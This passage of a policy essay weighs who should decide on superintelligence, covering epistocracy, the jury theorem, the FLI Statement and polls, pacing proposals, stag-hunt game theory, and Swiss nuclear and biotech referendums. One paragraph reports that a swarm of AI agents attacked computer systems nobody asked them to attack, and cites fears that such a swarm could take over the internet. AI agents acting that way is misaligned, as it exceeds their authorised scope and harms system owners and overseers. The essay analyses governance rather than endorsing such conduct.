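Landemore takes the claim about diversity from a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and critics have focused on it. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) notes that her case rests heavily on their studies. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) argues that the informal versions of the theorem that reach democratic theorists are inaccurate, and that binary choices cannot satisfy its assumptions. The theorem would then not apply to most referendums, where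 voters choose between yes and no.

A more modest version of the argument, which the philosopher David Estlund credits to Aristotle in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), does not need the theorem. The best student in a class would score higher on a test in a team with the next few best than alone, even though adding them lowers the team's average ability. This is a good reason for the wisest person to consult others, but not yet a reason to give everybody a vote, since the wise could listen to a public discussion and then decide by themselves.

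In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. If one of two options is correct, each voter is more likely than not to pick it, and voters' errors are independent, then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right.

If three voters are each independently right 55% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are. The chance of this is 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57%. For any odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* voters from *n*. With 101 voters at 55%, it is about 84%. But if each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, because a large group also magnifies a tendency to be wrong.

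The last column below shows what happens when voters share a source of error. In this made-up example, everyone relies on the same news reports. When the reports are sound, which is three times in four, each voter is right 60% of the time. When they are misleading, each voter is right only 40% of the time. Each voter is still right 55% of the time on average.

| Voters | Independent, 55% right | Independent, 45% right | Shared source, 55% right on average |
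|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 75% |

If voters rely on the same reports, and those reports mislead nearly every large majority one time in four, the majority cannot be right more than 75% of the time, however many people vote. If the reports were misleading more often than not, adding voters would make the majority less likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the general lesson as "group performance in the limit is as good as the facts". A secret ballot does not help, because voters who never influence one another can still have read the same reports.

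Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions about voters. Roughly, voters' errors look independent only after one accounts for everything the voters have in common, such as a misleading report. But then, in some cases, the typical voter will be more likely wrong than right.

Landemore accepts that shared prejudices would make majority decisions worse, but thinks the problem is unlikely to be severe in a liberal society that encourages dissent. AI may be a harder case than most because much of what voters know about frontier models comes from the few companies that build them, and voters may increasingly turn to those companies' chatbots for information. A panel of specialists is not obviously safer, since its members may have the same training, employer and financial interests. The theorem implies that whichever group has more independent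 sources of information will tend to decide better. Outside testing of AI models would help both the public and the experts.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the traditional argument: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule. Brennan's argument starts instead from criminal trials. He imagines a jury that ignored the evidence, another that relied on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicted a man for being Muslim. Nobody thinks the state should enforce their verdicts, even if a verdict happened to be correct. He generalises:

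1. Nobody may force a high-stakes decision on others unless competent, reasonable people made it in a competent, reasonable way.
2. Elections force high-stakes decisions on everyone.
3. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
4. So those voters should not have the vote, and a state might use an exam to screen them out.

Brennan attributes voters' ignorance to incentives rather than laziness. One vote almost never changes a result, so a person has little reason to study monetary policy, let alone machine learning.

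Estlund replies that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. He writes in Cato Unbound (2006) that even if Catholics are right about what the laws should be, this does not make them legitimate rulers over everyone else, and that the same is true of economists. The same argument would apply to AI engineers. He thinks a claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

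The hardest case for Estlund is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give everyone at least one vote and educated people more. Estlund grants that a better educated population would rule more wisely, but denies that giving educated people extra votes must have the same effect. If the people who sought an education were more racist than the rest, even afterwards, their prejudice could cancel out what they had learned. The same objection applies to expert control of AI. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and one can reasonably worry that their interests distort their judgement more than their knowledge improves it.

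Brennan answers that he said only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He also admits that his exam has problems. For example, a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but follows her well-informed sister's advice might vote perfectly well and still fail. He concludes that both systems are unjust but that restricted voting is less so. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that nobody has to choose between them, because a well-functioning representative democracy already produces knowledgeable rule in a way that avoids Estlund's objections.

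I would not read Brennan's principle as a defence of leaving AI to its developers.

It requires that competent people make each decision competently. A company that builds AI faster than it thinks wise because its rivals are doing so fails that test as clearly as a careless voter does.

### Settling for too little

A stranger objection is that the public would be too easily pleased.

1. Superintelligence could open up resources far beyond Earth. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, with room for something like 10³⁵ human lives.
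2. A future that used these resources well would be vastly better than one that left them alone.
3. Voters and ordinary politicians care mostly about health, income and safety on Earth, and would gladly accept a pleasant future that gave up the rest.
4. So ordinary institutions should not make the final choice.

The comparison between the two futures assumes that value keeps growing with the number of good lives. Many people reject this. Someone who cares about how well people live, rather than how many there are, would see little loss if people lived happily on Earth and never settled space. Giving the choice to AI companies would not obviously help either. Truthdig describes their leaders as driven by fantasies of colonising the cosmos, but that desire doesn't show they would use space well. Anyone who accepts the whole argument still has to explain who would pick the wiser decision-makers,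 and how.

Voters might not have to choose between the two futures. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a very rich world a tiny share of resources could satisfy many values at once, a condition they call "epsilon-magnanimity". On this view, people could have all they wanted on Earth and let their descendants decide what to do with the stars, so a modest choice would be a disaster only if it were irreversible.

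### What a good decision would have to achieve

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift people's priorities, whatever their politics, rather than starting from a theory of justice. For example, someone who now cares only a little about redistribution should care more if it becomes extremely cheap. Bostrom and colleagues group the resulting aims under four headings.

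| Heading | Aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reach safe superintelligence, and soon enough for living people to benefit; make it behave as intended; be able to stabilise the world if failed cooperation would otherwise cause catastrophe; avoid chaos |
| Allocation | Give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the gains; satisfy values that cost very little; avoid needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power |
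| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; coordinate the creation of new beings |
| Process | Decide with unusual wisdom and technical understanding; act quickly, or slow AI down enough to act slowly; adapt laws and norms to new circumstances |

None of these aims requires that the public decide. The wise decision-maker could be one person or a large group. Bostrom and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and covers only what is special about superintelligence, so the omission is not a rejection of democracy. But some of the aims are in tension with democracy. Stabilising the world might take a singleton or intensive global surveillance, which is the sort of power that Pettit fears. The need for speed seems to count against referendums and long debates, though the aim also allows for slowing AI development until institutions can keep up.

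### Values and facts in the four decisions

The arguments about competence are strongest when a question has a right answer that experts are more likely to know. The jury theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many political decisions depend on both empirical and moral facts, and that philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist. The four decisions about AI involve both empirical and moral questions, to different degrees.

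Whether to build superintelligence depends partly on how likely it is to kill people, a factual question that nobody can answer with much confidence. But people could agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to take it. Suppose everyone believed that superintelligence had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of curing most diseases. A healthy 20-year-old might refuse the gamble and a dying 70-year-old might take it, without either being mistaken. Others might not want a world run by superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe.

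When a society decides how fast to develop advanced AI, specialists can estimate how much safer another year of research would make a system and what rival countries would do in the meantime. But they have no special authority on how to weigh people who would die during the delay against later generations who would inherit the risk.

What AI systems may do is the most technical of the four, at least in part. Testers can find out whether a model helps people break into computer networks, and a popular vote on that would be silly. But testing can't settle how a chatbot should discuss religion or abortion. Even deciding what counts as "sufficient safeguards" requires judging how much danger is acceptable, so a company that sets the threshold is making a moral choice as well as an engineering one.

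Who should control advanced AI systems and receive the gains is mostly a question of values, though facts determine what sharing would cost. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year. Economists can say whether such growth is likely and how taxes would affect it, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide whether the owners of the AI systems should pay.

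## Public approval as a condition for building superintelligence

Even if every expert agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, people might not want one. Some campaigners therefore want to require public approval, as well as evidence of safety, before one is built. Others would let development continue but give the public a say in its pace.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad agreement among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Scientists and the public would therefore each have a veto.

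The signatories disagree about much else. Those named in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures. Because people chose whether to sign, that number doesn't measure what most people think.

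One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, says the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the scientific condition well but leaves out the requirement for public approval, which would allow the public to reject a superintelligence even if every scientist considered it safe.

The scope of the prohibition is also unclear. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces the Statement's preamble, which describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. FLI's press release uses "most" instead. A developer would reach "most" well before "essentially all", so the wording affects when the prohibition would start to apply.

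### The poll released with it

Alongside the Statement, FLI published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

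Sixty-four percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides them into 30% who opposed ever developing it and 34% who would allow it "only after confirmation" that it was safe and controllable. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the other much-quoted figure, the 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible".

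FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure requires counting everyone outside the 5% as an opponent of racing. But Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as ambiguous and another 16% as "bought in", a group that also includes people happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The 64% is a much better measure of opposition.

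Even the 64% who answered "never" or "only after confirmation" didn't endorse the Statement as written. The first answer is stricter than the Statement and the second matches its safety condition, but neither mentions public approval. When the pollsters asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies in fourth place. The survey is therefore decent evidence that Americans want experts to check superintelligence first, but weak evidence that they want to decide the matter themselves.

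The same respondents also supported policies that are hard to combine. They rated several approaches separately, and 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development while 64% backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Regulating AI "like software" got more total support than the pause, so at least 28% must have supported both. Someone could therefore cite these results to argue either that the public had bought in or that it hadn't.

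### Newer polls

Pollsters have since asked many questions about how fast AI is being developed, though most were not about superintelligence. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls and includes the wording of their questions.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
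| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
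| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart. In the CBS poll, 55% of respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. News between the two polls may explain some of the gap, but Quinnipiac's question also gave people a reason to slow down and a point at which the delay would end, which makes caution easier to choose. In the CBS poll, 41% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats wanted companies to stop or slow down.

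*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports a similar result for a stronger policy. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Question wording alone is unlikely to explain such consistent majorities for caution, but it could affect their size, which would matter under a rule that required "strong" approval.

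### What would count as strong public buy-in

The Statement does not specify who must agree. FLI's poll covered one country, and a national vote on superintelligence would leave out most of the people affected, who live elsewhere. A worldwide poll is possible, but a worldwide vote would need every government to hold one honestly, including those that do not hold honest elections now.

Unlike a referendum, a poll can be repeated every month and can reach people who never vote. But Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, calls polls only broad indicators of how people may judge different proposals. A referendum gives people a fixed text, a campaign in which to hear both sides, and a reason to take the answer seriously. It is also slow, and somebody has to write the question, which has become harder in the United States. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day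 of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September President Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. A ballot question about prohibiting superintelligence, if written in the government's vocabulary, could now seem to cover every chatbot.

A requirement for public approval also needs a threshold. If the 30% of Americans who said "never" would not change their minds, support could not exceed 70%. A simple majority would then require about 71% of everyone else to say yes, a two-thirds majority would require about 95% of them, and a three-quarters majority would be impossible. A high threshold might therefore amount to a permanent ban that nobody had openly voted for, but a simple majority would let the country go ahead while nearly half of its people objected to a risk that could kill them.

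Someone also has to certify the result, and will have a lot of discretion in doing so. The most detailed attempt to turn the Statement into law puts governments in charge of the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An executive council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern the agreement and could change the limits. The council is kept small so that it can adapt quickly. But public approval would influence it only through governments, and Chinese citizens cannot vote theirs out.

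Companies might also try to manufacture approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers people there saying "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would be angry and not let the company build it. There is nothing wrong with persuading voters, and a company with a good case should make it, but a frontier developer could advertise on a scale its critics can't match.

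The Statement covers how the prohibition might end but has no provision for reinstating it. If people approved a superintelligent system and then changed their minds after seeing what it did, their objection would matter only if somebody could still switch the system off, which may not be possible. Approval that expired before each large increase in capability would be safer than a single vote, because people could withdraw it by declining to renew it.

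### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks any attempt to turn the Statement into policy "would not feel nice to sign". According to Mowshowitz, Ball argues that a prohibition fails unless it covers the whole world, and that a body able to enforce it everywhere would have essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

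The danger is serious, since a bad world authority would leave people nowhere to escape to. But the same danger arises if a company or country wins the race to superintelligence, so Ball's argument does not by itself favour going ahead. One of his critics also pointed out that societies do not centralise power when they ban technologies they consider unsafe. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some authoritarian risk, though they think it would be less than on the current trajectory. They also admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead.

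Tegmark defended the Statement's vagueness by comparing it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters rightly called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. I think Ball is right, and the comparison has another weakness. Reformers could point to children already working in factories, but by the time anyone can point to a superintelligence, it may be too late to prohibit one. The blogger Scott Alexander offered a better defence, arguing that a statement of values lets people discover that many others share their concern, and that they can work out a plan afterwards.

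Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "never". He objected to the condition that superintelligence first be shown to be safe, because he could not see how the research needed to show this could continue. Kokotajlo had assumed that this clause was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, the conditions of safety and public approval overlap, because the acceptable level of risk is part of what the public would be approving.

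A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such criteria. Probably very few did in advance. People mostly gave their approval by using a technology, and they put up with accidents while they learned. That works if the accidents are survivable. The case for seeking approval before building superintelligence is that its accidents might not be survivable.

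### Slowing down instead of stopping

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had moved from whether to build superintelligence to how quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities for two reasons. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors, which was speeding up development. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

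He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He also said that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. The extra time would not give the public power over the pace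 itself.

Several critics questioned who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that racing is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. These reasons for wanting someone else to set the pace would be just as good if Amodei were entirely sincere.

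Competition law is a more practical obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver, and that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman thought his company could proceed with safety work without waiting for a waiver.

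Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Instead, on 29 September, he got six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page pact, which Trump called "morally binding", provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but essentially leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it "a start". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Public approval is not among them. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, which puts him at odds with the Statement.

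### Why rivals who want to slow down may still race

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that even if the chief executives all agreed, the race would continue. They see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Fear of China is the companies' main argument against binding rules, so ending the race between the countries would remove the companies' best excuse.

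Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a "stag hunt", a game theory problem named after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only because he expects someone else to.

Some made-up payoffs show how much a developer must trust its rivals for holding to a slower pace to be worthwhile. Suppose it gets 4 if it and all its rivals hold to the slower pace, 3 if it races, whatever the others do, and 0 if it holds while any rival races. If it thinks all the others will hold with probability *p*, holding is worth 4*p* on average, which beats 3 only if *p* is more than 75%.

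The more rivals there are, the more reliable each must be. If *n* rivals decide independently and each holds with probability *r*, they all hold with probability *r*ⁿ. For a 75% chance that four rivals all hold, *r* has to be about 93%, since 0.93⁴ is roughly 0.75.

| Number of rivals | Reliability needed from each if racing pays 3 | If racing pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 71% |
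| 4 | 93% | 84% |
| 9 | 97% | 93% |

Small changes in trust can therefore change what everyone does, even if nobody becomes more public-spirited. If a developer thinks each of its four rivals is 90% reliable, holding is worth about 2.6 and it should race. At 95%, holding is worth about 3.3 and it should hold.

If one law made all four rivals hold or race together, they would count as a single rival in the model, and 75% would be enough again. But a national law would not bind rivals in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

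The remedy depends on whether this really is a stag hunt. Suppose that racing while everyone else holds back has a payoff of 5, because the winner dominates the others. A developer then does better by racing whether or not its rivals hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would fix it, though penalties might. Trump's remark fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Amodei's view is closer to the stag hunt, since he argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." Landemore and Tang's proposal depends on powerful people coming to share Amodei's view.

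### An assembly as the trusted witness

In a stag hunt, people need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verifying. But a company that chooses its own evaluators and defines the risk thresholds they apply will not reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang suggest that the witness be a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the AI companies and national governments.

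In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Landemore argues that elected officials, experts and AI companies should not be the only ones to decide what AI is for and what its limits are, and proposes global public consultation and deliberation. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* had already made a case for using a global citizens' assembly to counter the AI race between nations. It notes that organisers have launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, but that most experiments in deliberation on AI have had little strategy for dealing with the powerful.

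*What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that citizens' assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because this work benefits from being slow. They would be less suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. An assembly could therefore sensibly set the thresholds that companies now set for themselves, and evaluators could report whether anyone had crossed them. This would make public approval a condition for going faster, provided that companies and governments had agreed to respect the assembly's decision.

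Catching cheats is harder because ordinary people can't tell whether a company is hiding a training run. The assembly would have to rely on evaluators, whose findings would depend on how much access they had. It could vouch for Chinese developers only if they admitted evaluators too. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China, which is useful but far less than agreeing to inspections. The assembly's independence would also be hard to protect, since Beijing might trust only Chinese members it had vetted, and Washington would be unlikely to trust those members.

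## Popular votes on nuclear power and biotechnology

Voters have already used the kind of veto that the Statement on Superintelligence would give the public. Since 1978, at least eight countries have held national votes on nuclear power, and Switzerland has also voted on genetically modified crops, stem cells and fertility treatment. Some of these votes stopped a technology for decades. Others settled little, often because of the ballot wording or the counting rules.

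### How a Swiss vote works

Switzerland has held far more of these votes than any other country. *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026* (Egger and Magni-Berton, 2026) describes Swiss citizens' powers as rights of initiative and veto. A popular initiative lets them write a constitutional amendment, and an optional referendum lets them challenge a law that parliament has passed.

An initiative goes through five steps:

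1. Between 7 and 27 citizens form a committee and write the text. The rules in International IDEA's *Materials to accompany an application for registration* let the Federal Chancellery, a government office, change a misleading title.
2. The committee has 18 months to collect 100,000 valid signatures.
3. The Federal Council, the seven-member government, recommends that parliament accept or reject the proposal. Parliament debates it and may draft an alternative.
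4. The government announces the date of the vote at least four months ahead.
5. According to the official guide, ch.ch's *Popular initiative*, the amendment passes if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the country's member states, support it.

Each canton counts as one vote, except for six that count as half a vote each, which makes 23 in all. A proposal therefore needs at least 12 of these votes. Tiny Uri counts as much as Zurich, so an initiative can win more than half of the national vote and still fail.

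The alternative drafted in step 3 is called a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal appears on the ballot beside the initiative, while an indirect one is an ordinary law that parliament offers in the hope that the committee will withdraw the initiative. The committee can withdraw it on the condition that voters don't reject the counter-proposal. If they do, the government has ten months from validating the result to put the original initiative to a vote, under the *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights*. Campaigners can therefore get much of what they want without winning a national vote.

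An optional referendum is simpler and much quicker than an initiative. Opponents of a new law have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, and a majority of voters decides; no majority of cantons is needed. Parliament passed the current law on nuclear plants in June 2026 and the vote will take place in February 2027, whereas the initiatives described below took between two and just over six years from submission to vote.

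| Date | Proposal | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 1979 | Build nuclear plants only with the consent of people nearby | about 50% | 51.2% No |
| 23 September 1990 | License no new nuclear plants for ten years | about 40% | 54.5% Yes |
| 23 September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power as soon as possible | about 40% | 52.9% No |
| 7 June 1998 | Ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms | 41.3% | 66.7% No |
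| 28 November 2004 | Allow research on stem cells from human embryos | 37% | 66.4% Yes |
| 27 November 2005 | Keep farming free of genetic modification for five years | 42.3% | 55.7% Yes |
| 27 November 2016 | Close nuclear plants after at most 45 years | about 45% | 54.2% No |
| 21 May 2017 | Adopt an energy law that bans new nuclear plants | about 43% | 58% Yes |

### Nuclear power in Switzerland

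Under the 1979 Swiss initiative, a new nuclear plant would have needed the consent of voters in its own commune, in the neighbouring communes and in every canton within 30 kilometres. Menzi (2010) reports in *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke*, a short history of the vote, that the government objected that the text required a majority of everyone entitled to vote. Non-voters would have counted as opponents, so at a turnout of 50% even unanimous support would not have been enough. Supporters of nuclear power feared that the initiative would in effect ban new plants.

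The initiative lost by about 45,000 votes out of 1.9 million. The government had asked experts to draft a stricter nuclear law as an informal alternative, and voters approved the law three months later.

In September 1990, Switzerland voted on two initiatives that opponents of nuclear power had submitted after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Voters accepted a ten-year moratorium on new plants and rejected a phase-out of existing ones. According to Menzi's *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* (2010), supporters of the moratorium wanted ten years to think and to research other sources of energy, while opponents feared an electricity shortage. The committee behind the moratorium had presented it as a careful change of direction that left a return to nuclear power possible.

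The pause ended on schedule in 2000. In 2003, 58% of voters rejected an initiative to extend it and 66% rejected another phase-out.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 reopened the question of nuclear power in Switzerland. The Green Party launched an initiative to close each plant after at most 45 years, and the government responded with a plan that banned new plants but let the old ones run for as long as they were safe. Voters rejected the initiative in November 2016 by 1,300,860 votes to 1,099,409, according to the Swiss Federal Council's decree on the result (2017). Lutz and Lebert (2017), in *Atomausstiegsinitiative*, surveyed 1,578 eligible voters and found that a clear majority of those who had voted opposed nuclear power (76%, according to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics). Four-fifths of No voters thought the initiative's exit plan unrealistic and feared that plants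 would close too soon. Six months later, 58% of voters approved the government's slower plan.

Parliament has now reversed its position on the ban. In June 2026 the lower house first voted 100 to 97 to send a bill lifting the ban back to the government, as World Radio Switzerland's *Parliament wants funding details on nuclear power* reports. Days later the same house approved the bill by 108 to 87, according to World Radio Switzerland. Parliament could pass the bill by simple majority because the ban was in an ordinary law, unlike the 1990 moratorium, which was in the constitution. The bill is an indirect counter-proposal to the "Stop the Blackout" initiative, whose committee is happy with the bill, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

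Swiss voters will have another say on 28 February 2027, because opponents of lifting the ban on new reactors submitted more than 131,000 signatures, and they needed only 50,000 to force a vote. *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (World Nuclear News, 2026) cites a September 2024 poll in which 53% favoured lifting the ban.

Lifting the ban might not lead to a single new reactor. *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), from the opposing campaign Nein zu neuen AKW, quotes the head of production at the power company BKW as saying that new plants are unrealistic under present conditions and would cost near the top of a range of 10 to 40 billion francs. BKW still belongs to the alliance campaigning for a Yes. Its positions are consistent because, according to the alliance, the law only allows someone to propose a plant, which would then go through the usual permits.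 Even if voters approve the law, investors will decide whether to build.

### Genes, embryos and crops

The 1998 "gene protection" initiative would have banned making, buying or passing on genetically modified animals, releasing modified organisms into the environment, and patenting modified animals and plants. The campaign was the most expensive in Swiss history up to then (Menzi 2010, *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative*). Drug companies and the centre-right parties opposed the initiative, and its opponents consistently called it the "gene ban initiative". Voters rejected it by two to one.

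But only 56% of voters favoured gene technology on principle. A majority expected it to produce treatments for incurable diseases, and many sceptics voted No because they did not want to lose such treatments. The campaign also pushed parliament towards regulation. Lawmakers backed a motion for permits, liability rules, labelling and an ethics commission, and passed a gene technology law in 2003.

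Voters continued to support medical uses of biotechnology. In 2000 about 72% rejected an initiative against test-tube fertilisation and donated sperm. Four years later anti-abortion and religious groups forced a referendum on a law allowing research on embryonic stem cells, and 66.4% of voters supported the law. According to Times Higher Education's *Swiss say 'yes' to stem cell research* (2004), the law let scientists take cells only from embryos up to seven days old and banned them from cloning embryos or trading in them. In 2015 and 2016, voters also approved the genetic testing of embryos before implantation.

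Voters were more willing to restrict biotechnology in farming. The 2005 initiative asked only for a five-year moratorium on genetically modified plants and animals in agriculture, with no limits on laboratory research, and it won in every canton. In French-speaking Switzerland, only 19% had supported the 1998 initiative, but *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten* (Menzi, 2010) reports that support there was now among the highest in the country, at 75.9% in Jura and 65.3% in Neuchâtel. Opinion may have shifted in seven years, but the simplest explanation is that the 2005 initiative didn't put cures at risk.

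The moratorium also restricted very little. The business federation economiesuisse opposed it but admitted in *Auftrag für mehr Forschung und liberale Öffnungszeiten* (2005) that it was practically irrelevant, since strict licensing already made commercial growing almost impossible for the next five years.

Many Yes voters had wanted to wait until research had advanced. A national research programme then studied modified plants and reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment. Parliament nevertheless extended the moratorium several times, most recently until the end of 2030. The nuclear moratorium of 1990, by contrast, ended because nobody won a vote to renew it. An expiry date guarantees only that somebody must reconsider the question, and it matters a good deal who does so.

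### Voting on a finished plant, and on three options

Austria had already built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when it held a referendum on 5 November 1978 on a law allowing the plant to start. Turnout was 64%, and 50.5% voted No, a margin of under 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote No whatever they thought of nuclear power. He stayed in office and won the next election. Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978, and the plant never opened.

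Holding the vote after Zwentendorf was built favoured the plant, because running a finished reactor is cheap compared with building another source of electricity. A rational voter who would have opposed building it might have agreed to switch it on. Austrians still voted No, so spending the money first does not guarantee approval. An earlier vote would have saved that money, though voters would have known less about what they were getting.

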